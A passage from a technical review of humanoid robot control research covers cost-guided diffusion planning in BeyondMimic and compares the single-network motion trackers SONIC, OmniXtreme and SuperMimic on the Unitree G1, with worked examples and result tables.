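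The derivation is exact for a finished movement. During denoising, τ is still partly noise, so its cost only approximates the cost of the final movement. Engineers therefore have to tune the strength of the push.

### One steering step with the joystick

The joystick gives a desired horizontal velocity g. The cost is

G = ½ Σ ‖v − g‖²,

where v is the pelvis's horizontal velocity and the sum runs over the present and the 16 predicted steps.

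Take a robot that is walking forwards at 0.6 m/s when the operator asks for 1.0 m/s:

1. The model receives the recent states and actions, along with a random τ.
2. Its estimate of the clean movement continues the walk at 0.6 m/s. All 16 predicted velocities are 0.4 m/s too low, which adds ½ × 16 × 0.4² = 1.28 to the cost.
3. The gradient for each velocity is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. The program moves the other way, and with a step size of 0.1 it raises each velocity to 0.64 m/s.
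4. These velocities no longer quite fit the predicted foot positions. In the next round, the network partly lowers the speed again and partly lengthens the stride, and it adjusts the actions to match.
5. After 20 rounds, the program sends the first actions to the joints and the model starts on a new plan.

The outcome is a compromise between the goal and the training data. To see how it depends on the strength of the push, assume that the unguided model would choose one speed for the whole stretch from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. If w is the weight on the cost, the average guided speed is

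(0.6/0.2² + 16w × 1.0) / (1/0.2² + 16w).

That gives 0.76 m/s for w = 1 and 0.90 m/s for w = 5. The next plan starts from this faster walk, so the robot can get closer to 1.0 m/s over several plans.

If the operator asked for a much higher speed, such as 3 m/s, with w = 5, the formula would give 2.4 m/s, nine standard deviations above the model's usual speed. A model trained only on walking has no examples at that speed, so it could produce a movement that no tracking policy ever performed, and the robot might well fall.

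The cost contains no turning rate, although the team's joystick test includes turns. The August preprint doesn't explain how a turn command enters the formula. Perhaps the program points g to one side and the model turns the robot to face that way, as people in walking recordings usually do.

### Waypoints and obstacles

For a waypoint, the cost has to bring the robot to a position and make it stop there. At a distance d from the waypoint, measured in metres, each predicted step adds

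(1 − e^(−2d)) × (distance to the waypoint)² + e^(−2d) × (speed)².

| Distance to the waypoint | Weight on distance | Weight on speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 m | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 m | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Walking fast adds almost nothing to the cost when the robot is far from the waypoint, but speed makes up most of the cost close to it, so the robot slows down as it approaches. The program treats the two weights as constants when it computes the gradient. Otherwise, a moving robot could lower its cost by staying away from the waypoint, where speed counts less.

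To avoid obstacles, the program approximates each part of the robot as a sphere and looks up its distance to the nearest surface in a signed distance field, a map that gives the distance at every point and becomes negative inside an object. If x is the gap between sphere and surface, the cost is −ln x for gaps of at least δ and a quadratic curve below that. With δ set to 0.1 m as an example, it takes these values:

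| Gap x | Cost | Strength of the push away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 m | 0.7 | 2 |
| 0.1 m | 2.3 | 10 |
| 0 (touching) | 3.8 | 20 |
| −0.1 m (inside the obstacle) | 6.3 | 30 |

The quadratic part matters because a half-finished plan may pass through an obstacle. A logarithm is infinite at zero and undefined below it, but the quadratic still pushes the plan in the right direction. The cost also covers all the robot's body parts, so it can keep an arm from hitting a post that the pelvis would clear.

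*UniPhys* (2025), a related method for animated characters, also uses this kind of cost guidance to reach goals and control speed.

### Body positions or joint angles

The model needs a description of the robot's state, and in August the team compared two. Both include the pelvis's position, orientation and velocity. The first adds the positions and velocities of all the robot's bodies, and the second adds the joint angles and joint speeds. With 30 bodies and 29 joints, the first uses 189 numbers per state and the second uses 67.

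Liao and colleagues ran each version 50 times on two tasks. In the first, the robot walked for 15 seconds while the program changed the robot's velocity by up to 0.5 m/s once a second. In the second, it had to walk forwards, walk backwards, turn left and turn right on command, for three seconds each.

| Description of the state | Walking with pushes | Following the joystick |
|---|---|---|
| Body positions | 100% | 80% |
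| Joint angles | 72% | 0% |

The walking test was run in simulation. The preprint doesn't specify where the joystick test was run, but the 50 runs of each version suggest that it was also in simulation.

Liao and colleagues attribute the difference to errors adding up along a limb. If the model's predictions for the hip and knee are each off by 0.05 radians, or about three degrees, and the thigh and shin are each 0.3 m long, the foot can be 4.5 cm out of place. When the model predicts the foot's position directly, an error at the hip does not automatically move the foot.

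Without guidance, the weaker version walked without falling in 72% of runs. With guidance, it failed every joystick run, even after careful tuning. According to the preprint, this is probably because its walking was already fragile and guidance pushed it further from the training data.

With 50 runs, the gap on both tasks is far too large to be chance. The 100% is less impressive than it sounds because a fall counted only when the robot's head dropped below 0.2 m, so a G1 that sank to its knees would still have passed. The joystick figure may be the better guide to how useful the model was. In that task, one run in five failed within 12 seconds of fairly simple commands.

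### Compressed actions for a cartwheel

The later version adds a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress data and restore it. The encoder turns an action a into a shorter list of numbers z, and the decoder turns z back into an action. In its standard form, such a network minimises

‖a − decoder(z)‖² + β × KL,

where KL measures how far the distribution of z is from a standard normal distribution and β sets how much that counts. The first part keeps the restored action accurate. The second keeps the values of z close together and without large gaps, so a slightly wrong z still tends to produce a sensible action. 商傳媒 reports that the diffusion model then generates its motion sequences from the compressed data.

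According to Frontier's summary, Liao and colleagues report in the later version of the paper that the model with compressed actions completed a cartwheel in simulation 95% of the time, compared with 5% for a version without them. The summary doesn't include the number of attempts, but even 20 each would mean 19 successes against one, so luck is an unlikely explanation. However, the result covers only one movement, and the summary doesn't identify which property of the compressed actions helped.

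A plausible explanation is that when a diffusion model generates the 29 joint setpoints directly, small errors in several joints may add up to a push that no tracking policy would have made. BeyondMimic's joints are soft, and their setpoints can change quickly when a hand or foot hits the floor. A decoder trained on real actions tends to restore combinations of setpoints that belong together. Walking leaves more time to correct such errors, which would explain why the August model could walk without compression.

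Other researchers had already used compressed actions for animated characters. *UniPhys* generates sequences of 32 frames, each with a 32-number code for the action and 366 numbers for the state.

The later version also reports the model's average error in following speed commands, again in simulation, as 12.14% for walking and 13.65% for running. If these are percentages of the requested speed, a robot told to walk at 1 m/s would be off by about 0.12 m/s. An operator with a joystick can easily correct that, but a robot walking on its own could be more than a metre out of position after ten seconds.

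### Running the model on the robot

The August model is a six-layer transformer, the type of network that language models also use, with 19.95 million parameters. Its 20 denoising rounds take about 20 milliseconds on an RTX 4060 Mobile, a graphics chip for laptops. That is as long as one control cycle of a tracking policy, so the program computes plans in a separate thread while the robot continues with earlier commands. Frontier's summary of the later version gives no parameter count, number of rounds or computing time, so we can't tell how the change to compressed actions affected model size or speed.

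Unlike the tracking policies, the distilled model in August depended on an outside computer with a laptop chip. *PredActor* (2026), a later diffusion controller, is meant to run on the robot itself.

Unlike in the tracking experiments, the team used a motion-capture system around the room to test the distilled model. The cameras located the robot and provided information about its surroundings for the cost functions. In the later version, the waypoint and obstacle demonstrations still relied on motion capture. They show that the robot can walk around an obstacle when given its position. Finding the obstacle with the robot's own sensors is a separate problem, and errors in locating it would change the distances used to calculate the cost.

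| Result | Version | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Walking with pushes, 100% | August 2025 | Simulation |
| Joystick success, 80% | August 2025 | Probably simulation |
| Joystick, waypoints and obstacles demonstrated | August 2025 | Physical G1 |
| Cartwheel, 95% | Later version | Simulation |
| Speed errors of 12.14% and 13.65% | Later version | Simulation |
| Walking to running, obstacle avoidance | Later version | Physical G1 |

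In the revised abstract, Liao and colleagues write that inpainting, joystick control and obstacle avoidance all transferred to hardware without further training. Neither the August preprint nor Frontier's summary of the later version gives hardware success rates, so the demonstrations show that the model can do these tasks on a real G1, but not how often it succeeds.

When the G1 fell or got caught on its support frame during tests, the distilled model mostly kept it still, and people could set it upright again. Policies trained by reinforcement learning often make a robot thrash in such situations. Staying still doesn't get the robot back on its feet, but it is encouraging for safety and makes the robot easier to handle in a laboratory. The observation is informal, with no count of how often this happened.

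### Where the model gets stuck

In August, Liao and colleagues identified switching between skills as a key limitation. They describe each skill as a curve in the space of possible movements, and the robot can switch skills where curves meet. Guidance can lead from a walk to a slow turn because the two share many poses. But a walk may have no nearby pose in common with a very different skill. Because guidance changes a movement only a little at a time, it would have to pass through movements to which the model assigns very low probability, and the network keeps pulling the movement back to the walk.

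The later version claims "seamless task switching", and the physical robot's change from walking to running supports this for two related skills. The team still reports that the model can get stuck repeating a motion pattern, so the problem seems smaller than in August but not solved.

The model also plans only 0.64 seconds ahead, which is 64 cm of walking at 1 m/s. If a waypoint lies behind a wide wall, the waypoint cost pulls the robot forwards while the obstacle cost pushes it back, and the model may find no path within 64 cm that scores better than standing still. A person would walk several metres sideways first. For the robot to do the same, another program would need to place intermediate waypoints around the wall.

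Guidance also works better for coarse goals than for fine ones. A joystick command leaves the stride, the arm swing and the timing of each step open. Reaching for a door handle constrains several of these at once, and the robot has to place its hand within a centimetre or two. Other groups are working on tasks that need finer goals. *DiPLO* (2026), for example, develops diffusion planning for loco-manipulation, in which a robot moves around and handles objects.

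State-estimation errors, which already caused falls when tracking policies got up from the floor, also affect the movements that the distilled model generates. If the estimator wrongly shows the robot drifting left, the model generates a movement that starts with that drift. The team could leave the unreliable inputs out of a tracking policy, but that would be harder here because the distilled model predicts the pelvis's velocity and the joystick cost acts directly on that prediction.

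*UniPhys* handles a similar problem in animation by labelling past frames as slightly noisy, without adding any noise to them, so that the model relies on them less. The August preprint describes no such step for BeyondMimic. Such a label would help more with small random errors than with an estimate that stays wrong in one direction.

Finally, the robot tends to stumble at the start and end of motions. Frontier's summary gives no cause. The model's reliance on a history of recent movement may contribute, since that history contains little information about which foot should move first when the robot has been standing still.

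## One network for every motion: SONIC, OmniXtreme and SuperMimic

BeyondMimic trains a new tracking policy for each recording. A single network for all recordings would avoid this repeated training, especially if it could also follow movements it wasn't trained on. Since November 2025, three teams have presented such networks for the G1, called SONIC, OmniXtreme and SuperMimic. All three use settings close to BeyondMimic's, so their results help show which parts of the shared setup still work when one network learns all the motions.

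### SONIC: 611 hours of motion and 128 GPUs

In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a single policy on 611 hours of motion capture, about 250 times the length of LAFAN1. *Science Robotics* published the later version (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). The team started with about 700 hours of recordings but removed movements, such as climbing stairs, that the robot can't perform on an empty floor. The largest network has 42 million parameters, and training took seven days on 128 GPUs, or about 21,000 GPU-hours.

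Luo and colleagues used BeyondMimic's rule for joint stiffness and damping, and its tracking reward with the same weights and error scales. They added a reward for accurate head, wrist and ankle positions, with an error scale of 10 cm, and small penalties for shaking and abrupt foot movements. They kept adaptive sampling with one-second bins, but capped the failure rates.

The policy's inputs changed more. SONIC receives ten future frames of the reference, spaced 0.1 seconds apart, so it has information about a landing about a second before it happens. It also receives ten past time steps, but no estimate of the robot's position or linear velocity. The network's encoder compresses the future frames into a "token" of 64 numbers, each rounded to one of 32 levels. Its decoder combines the token with the sensor readings and outputs the 29 joint commands.

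To test the policy on new motions, the team held back 182 kinds of movement from training, along with some performances of the kinds it did train on. It also tested on PHUMA, a dataset other researchers had reconstructed largely from video. For comparison, it trained a single network on LAFAN1 with BeyondMimic's public code, and ran Any2Track, another tracker trained on LAFAN1.

| Success in MuJoCo | New kinds of movement | New performances of known kinds | PHUMA |
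|---|---|---|---|
| SONIC | 98.7% | 99.6% | 97.0% |
| BeyondMimic's code, one network | 81.6% | 85.8% | 73.4% |
| Any2Track | 31.1% | 38.4% | 58.6% |

Luo and colleagues caution that the training data differed, so the table mainly shows the effect of scale and how well each network performs on other datasets. It can't show that SONIC's design is better than BeyondMimic's. The 81.6% is a respectable result for BeyondMimic's settings, which its team had tuned for one recording at a time. A network trained with them on about two and a half hours of motion still completed four fifths of the new kinds of movement. However, the test clips average about eight seconds, compared with more than three and a half minutes for a LAFAN1 recording.

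Experiments that varied one factor at a time give better evidence that scale helps. Increasing the network from 1.2 to 42 million parameters cut failures on new kinds of movement from 2.0% to 0.4%, and the average position error from 27.7 to 23.8 mm. More data and more GPUs also helped. Since even the smallest network completed 98% of the clips, network size alone explains little of SONIC's lead.

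On a physical G1, SONIC's policy completed 122 of 123 motions, with one attempt at each. This is stronger evidence of reliability than BeyondMimic's list of completed clips, because it counts every attempt. The position error relative to the robot's root was 25.7 mm, compared with 22.3 mm in simulation, but the error at the feet rose from 29.0 mm in simulation to 53.7 mm on the robot. SONIC's weak point is prolonged contact with the floor. In simulation, it failed at a "zombie crawl" and at sitting cross-legged, neither of which was in its training data.

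### Following movements as they are made up

A network that can follow new motions doesn't need a finished recording. With SONIC, a robot can copy a person in front of a webcam, follow an operator in a virtual-reality headset, or perform movements that another model generates from text or music. Separate encoders turn human and robot movements into the same kind of token, so SONIC can switch between these sources without retraining. A library of separate tracking policies can't follow these movements, because each movement is created only moments before the robot performs it. BeyondMimic's distilled diffusion model also responds to live commands, but it generates its own movement and can't copy one that a person supplies.

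Luo and colleagues also connected SONIC to GR00T N1.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into actions. In the hardest task, the robot picked up a drinks can, walked to a bin, opened the lid with a foot pedal and threw the can in. It succeeded in six of its ten attempts. When GR00T had to predict full body poses instead of tokens, the robot never succeeded. Using tokens therefore seems to make it much easier for GR00T to control the robot, although ten attempts per task is a small sample.

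### OmniXtreme: separate experts, then one network

In *OmniXtreme*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that tracking quality collapses as a motion library becomes larger and more varied, especially for fast movements. They call this the "generality barrier" and say it arises because motions interfere with each other during training and because real motors can't do everything simulated motors can.

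Interference arises because each update has to serve all the motions. Let g₁ and g₂ be the directions in which the weights should move to improve a flip and a walk. A small step along g₁ + g₂ changes the flip's score in proportion to

g₁ · (g₁ + g₂) = ‖g₁‖² + g₁ · g₂.

If g₂ is three times as long as g₁ and points 120 degrees away from it, the result is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 in units of ‖g₁‖², so the update makes the flip worse. Training on a library with many walks and few flips can keep producing such updates.

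Wang and colleagues tested the claim by training on more and more extreme motions and checking performance on the same ten each time. When they trained one network on all the motions at once with reinforcement learning, a method for which they cite BeyondMimic, it lost accuracy gradually at first and then began to fail much more often. Luo and colleagues instead found that tracking improved as the training data grew. Both results can be true, because SONIC used far more computing power and trained mostly on walking, gestures, acting and combat, whereas Wang and colleagues kept adding flips and breakdance moves.

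Their remedy starts much like BeyondMimic, with a separate expert policy for each motion. They then train one network to copy the experts. This network controls the simulated robot, and in every situation it reaches, the expert for that motion computes the correct action for the network to copy. Because these situations include ones caused by the network's own mistakes, it also learns to correct them.

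It generates actions by flow matching, a relative of diffusion. Training mixes the expert's action a with random noise ε,

a_t = (1 − t)a + tε,

and teaches the network v to predict the difference ε − a. To act, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted difference in small steps. Suppose the expert's action is 0.6 and the noise is −0.4. The difference is −1.0, so two half-steps lead from −0.4 to 0.1 and then to 0.6.

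In the second stage, Wang and colleagues, who included engineers from Unitree, freeze this network and train a small one to correct its actions. The simulator now reduces each motor's available torque as its speed increases. For example, if the limit starts to fall at 10 rad/s and reaches zero at 20 rad/s, half the torque remains at 15 rad/s. The reward also penalizes hard braking, because peaks in absorbed power can trigger the real robot's overcurrent protection. A knee that bends at 10 rad/s against a torque of 60 N m absorbs 600 watts.

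The following results come from simulation. All the methods trained on LAFAN1 plus about 60 extreme motions, with networks of matched capacity.

| Method | Success, whole library | Success, extreme motions | Success, new motions | Position error, new motions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, reinforcement learning | 83.0% | 79.5% | 85.3% | 57 mm |
| Experts copied into an ordinary network | 94.9% | 89.2% | 86.0% | 59 mm |
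| Experts copied by flow matching | 97.2% | 95.2% | 89.2% | 56 mm |
| Flow matching plus correction (OmniXtreme) | 98.5% | 95.6% | 89.5% | 56 mm |

Most of the gain on the whole library comes from training the experts separately, since an ordinary network that copies them already reaches 94.9%. Flow matching matters more for the extreme motions. On new motions, the advantage shrinks to about four percentage points and the position error hardly changes. OmniXtreme is therefore mainly a way to fit many known, difficult motions into one network. Wang and colleagues say they can often add a motion later by training only the correction, but the first version needs an expert for every motion.

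The real G1 succeeded in 143 of 157 attempts at 24 extreme motions, or 91%. The rate was 96% for flips and 80% for acrobatics, which had only 15 attempts. The second stage mattered much more on hardware than in simulation. Without it, flips and breakdancing were unstable and acrobatics always failed. Realistic motor limits were enough to stabilize the flips, while breakdancing also needed stronger randomization, and acrobatics needed the braking penalty as well. These tests give more direct evidence about what transfer to hardware requires than BeyondMimic's, which didn't vary the motor model.

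### SuperMimic: training through a learned model

Liao and Sreenath, who worked on BeyondMimic, published *SuperMimic* with colleagues in October 2026. The team trained one network from scratch, without separate experts, and changed the learning algorithm instead of adding GPUs.

BeyondMimic and SONIC both use PPO, which treats the simulator as a black box. If the robot's torso is 5 cm too low, PPO has to work out from many noisy attempts which of the 29 joints should have pushed harder. SuperMimic trains a second neural network, the *world model*, to predict what the simulator will do:

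s_{t+1} ≈ f(s_t, a_t, ξ),

where s is the robot's state, a the action and ξ the friction and other properties that randomization varies. Because f is a smooth function, the program can calculate how a small change in an action would alter a later reward. For a reward two steps away, the direct effect is

∂r/∂a_t = ∂r/∂s_{t+2} · ∂s_{t+2}/∂s_{t+1} · ∂s_{t+1}/∂a_t.

A full calculation also includes how the policy's later actions would change. One backward pass through 32 predicted steps gives the effect of all 928 joint commands at once.

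Training repeats three steps:

1. The current policy controls 4,096 robots in the ordinary simulator, and the program stores what happens.
2. The world model learns to reproduce stretches of eight time steps from this data.
3. The policy improves by practising inside the world model for 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds. A critic estimates the reward beyond that point.

The method suits a large motion library because every movement obeys the same physics. As the training data grew from 1 to 264 hours, the world model's prediction error stayed about the same. The model also runs more than ten times as fast as the simulator at the batch sizes used in training.

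To isolate the effect of the learning algorithm, SuperMimic trained two networks on all 40 LAFAN1 recordings with the same reward, inputs and randomization. One used SuperMimic's algorithm, and the other used PPO with BeyondMimic's settings. The score is the total reward divided by the highest possible total, so a policy that tracks perfectly for half a recording and then falls scores 0.5. SuperMimic's algorithm reached 0.82 after 1.2 hours on one GPU. In 18 hours, PPO reached only 0.60 on one GPU and 0.72 on eight.

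Lu and Chen (2026) independently tested SuperMimic against PPO in *∇Mimic*, though they were promoting a rival method. In their simulator, PPO with BeyondMimic's configuration reached 0.721 after six hours and stayed below 0.82 in three longer runs. SuperMimic's official code levelled off at 0.838, somewhat below the 0.866 its developers had reported after three hours. These results therefore support SuperMimic's large advantage over PPO.

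Lu and Chen also question whether the world model is necessary. They calculate the derivatives of the simulator itself, which are exact but can become enormous when contacts change abruptly. In one training run with an older method, one sample's derivative was more than two billion times the median. Limiting each sample's derivative to three times the median fixed the problem, and their policy passed 0.866 in 5.3 minutes. The speed-up thus seems to come from using derivatives, whether they come from a learned model or the simulator.

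### How far SuperMimic beats SONIC

SuperMimic also compares its policy with the SONIC network that NVIDIA released, using 129,514 motions from BONES-SEED, the public part of SONIC's data. SONIC failed on 179 motions. SuperMimic's policy failed on 25 within three hours of training on one GPU, and on none after 9.8 hours on two GPUs.

| Motions failed in simulation | SONIC | SuperMimic, 1 GPU for 3 h | SuperMimic, 2 GPUs for 9.8 h |
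|---|---|---|---|
| Flips (44) | 44 | 1 | 0 |
| Side rolls (22) | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| Broad jumps (24) | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Resting on the floor or getting up (99) | 28 | 8 | 0 |
| All others (129,325) | 70 | 14 | 0 |

SONIC failed on only 0.14% of the motions, but those included every flip and every side roll. This supports Wang and colleagues' warning that a single network trained on every motion tends to fail at the most difficult ones. However, SuperMimic learned the flips together with everything else, which weakens their explanation. The problem seems to lie more in how PPO learns than in the use of a single network.

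The SuperMimic team states several limits. Both networks had trained on the test motions, so the result doesn't show which would do better on new ones. The test counted failures using SuperMimic's own stopping rule, which SONIC's training and published tests did not use. SuperMimic also trained on 264 hours of motion instead of 611, and on a different GPU with up to 5.5 times the peak speed for some calculations. The team says these differences are far too small to explain a more than thousandfold reduction in GPU-hours.

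The simulated test also included no sensor noise or random variation in the robot. During its week of training, SONIC's network learned to accept human poses and partial commands as well as to track motions.

On a physical G1, SuperMimic performed a skipping jump, a side roll, a 90-degree flip and a 360-degree flip. The paper doesn't report the number of attempts, so the hardware evidence is much weaker than for SONIC or OmniXtreme.

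### Which parts of BeyondMimic's setup survived

The three systems differ from BeyondMimic mainly in what the policy receives and how it learns.

| | BeyondMimic | SONIC | OmniXtreme | SuperMimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past time steps | Last action only | 10 | Several | 10 |
| Reference frames | Current | 10 future | As in BeyondMimic | 10 future |
| Estimated position and linear velocity | Yes, but optional | No | No | No |
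| Variation in the torso's centre of mass | Up to 5 cm | Up to 10 cm | Up to 5 cm | Up to 5 cm |
| Random pushes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learning | PPO for each recording | PPO on all motions | PPO for each motion, copying, PPO correction | Learned model, all motions |

SuperMimic leaves out the pushes because its world model can't predict such sudden jumps in velocity. The reward has changed little. SONIC keeps all of BeyondMimic's tracking terms and adds one, and SuperMimic changes only the penalties. A reward designed for any single motion therefore also works when one network learns many. The inputs have changed more. All three later systems give the policy a history and drop the position estimate that caused some of BeyondMimic's falls on hardware.

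The July 2026 study by Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, which changed one feature of a standard policy at a time, supports adding a history. The case for future frames is weaker, because the standard policy completed every test motion without them. They are therefore not essential for walking, dancing and gestures, although they may matter more for a flip.

Amadio and Mingo Hoffman also tried training a teacher with perfect information from the simulator and using it to guide a second policy. This reduced the error in joint angles by 6%, but made the pelvis's orientation 8% less accurate and required a second training run. The small benefit is consistent with OmniXtreme's large gain from copying experts, because Amadio and Mingo Hoffman used easier motions and trained one teacher on all of them, so the teacher had the same interference as the student.

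The study covers one robot, and changing one feature at a time can't show which features depend on each other. No version fell in the simulated tests, so the results also can't show which choices prevent falls in harder motions.

### Separate policies or one network

BeyondMimic's developers use a separate policy for each recording, but none of these teams compared its network with that setup. When they use BeyondMimic as a baseline, a single network has to learn all the motions. The baselines' poor scores therefore don't show that separate policies track badly.

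*Bionic Human-Motion Style Transfer for Physically Executable Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robots* (2026) has the closest test. It compares expert policies for groups of similar motions with a single network distilled from them. On 64 stylised motions in simulation, the experts tracked best and the single network was slightly worse. The researchers still chose the single network for the robot, because using the experts requires someone to select the right one for each motion.

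For a fixed programme, such as a stage show with ten dances, separate policies are still a sensible choice. Each can specialise in its own recording, and adding an eleventh dance can't make the other ten worse. If the robot falls during one dance, the team only has to retrain that policy. The method also needs no large motion library, and the code is public.

A single network is the better choice when nobody knows the movements in advance, as in remote control or household tasks. It used to take far more resources to train, but SuperMimic has largely removed that disadvantage. The later *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* builds on SuperMimic's method and describes a policy that first learns by imitation and then improves through a learned world model. The policy can follow incomplete commands, such as where one hand should be in half a second, and generate the rest of the movement.

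A network that performs many motions still has to be retrained when it can't perform a new one. SONIC couldn't sit cross-legged, and OmniXtreme failed on about one new motion in ten. Because the same network also produces every other movement, the team then has to check that those still work.
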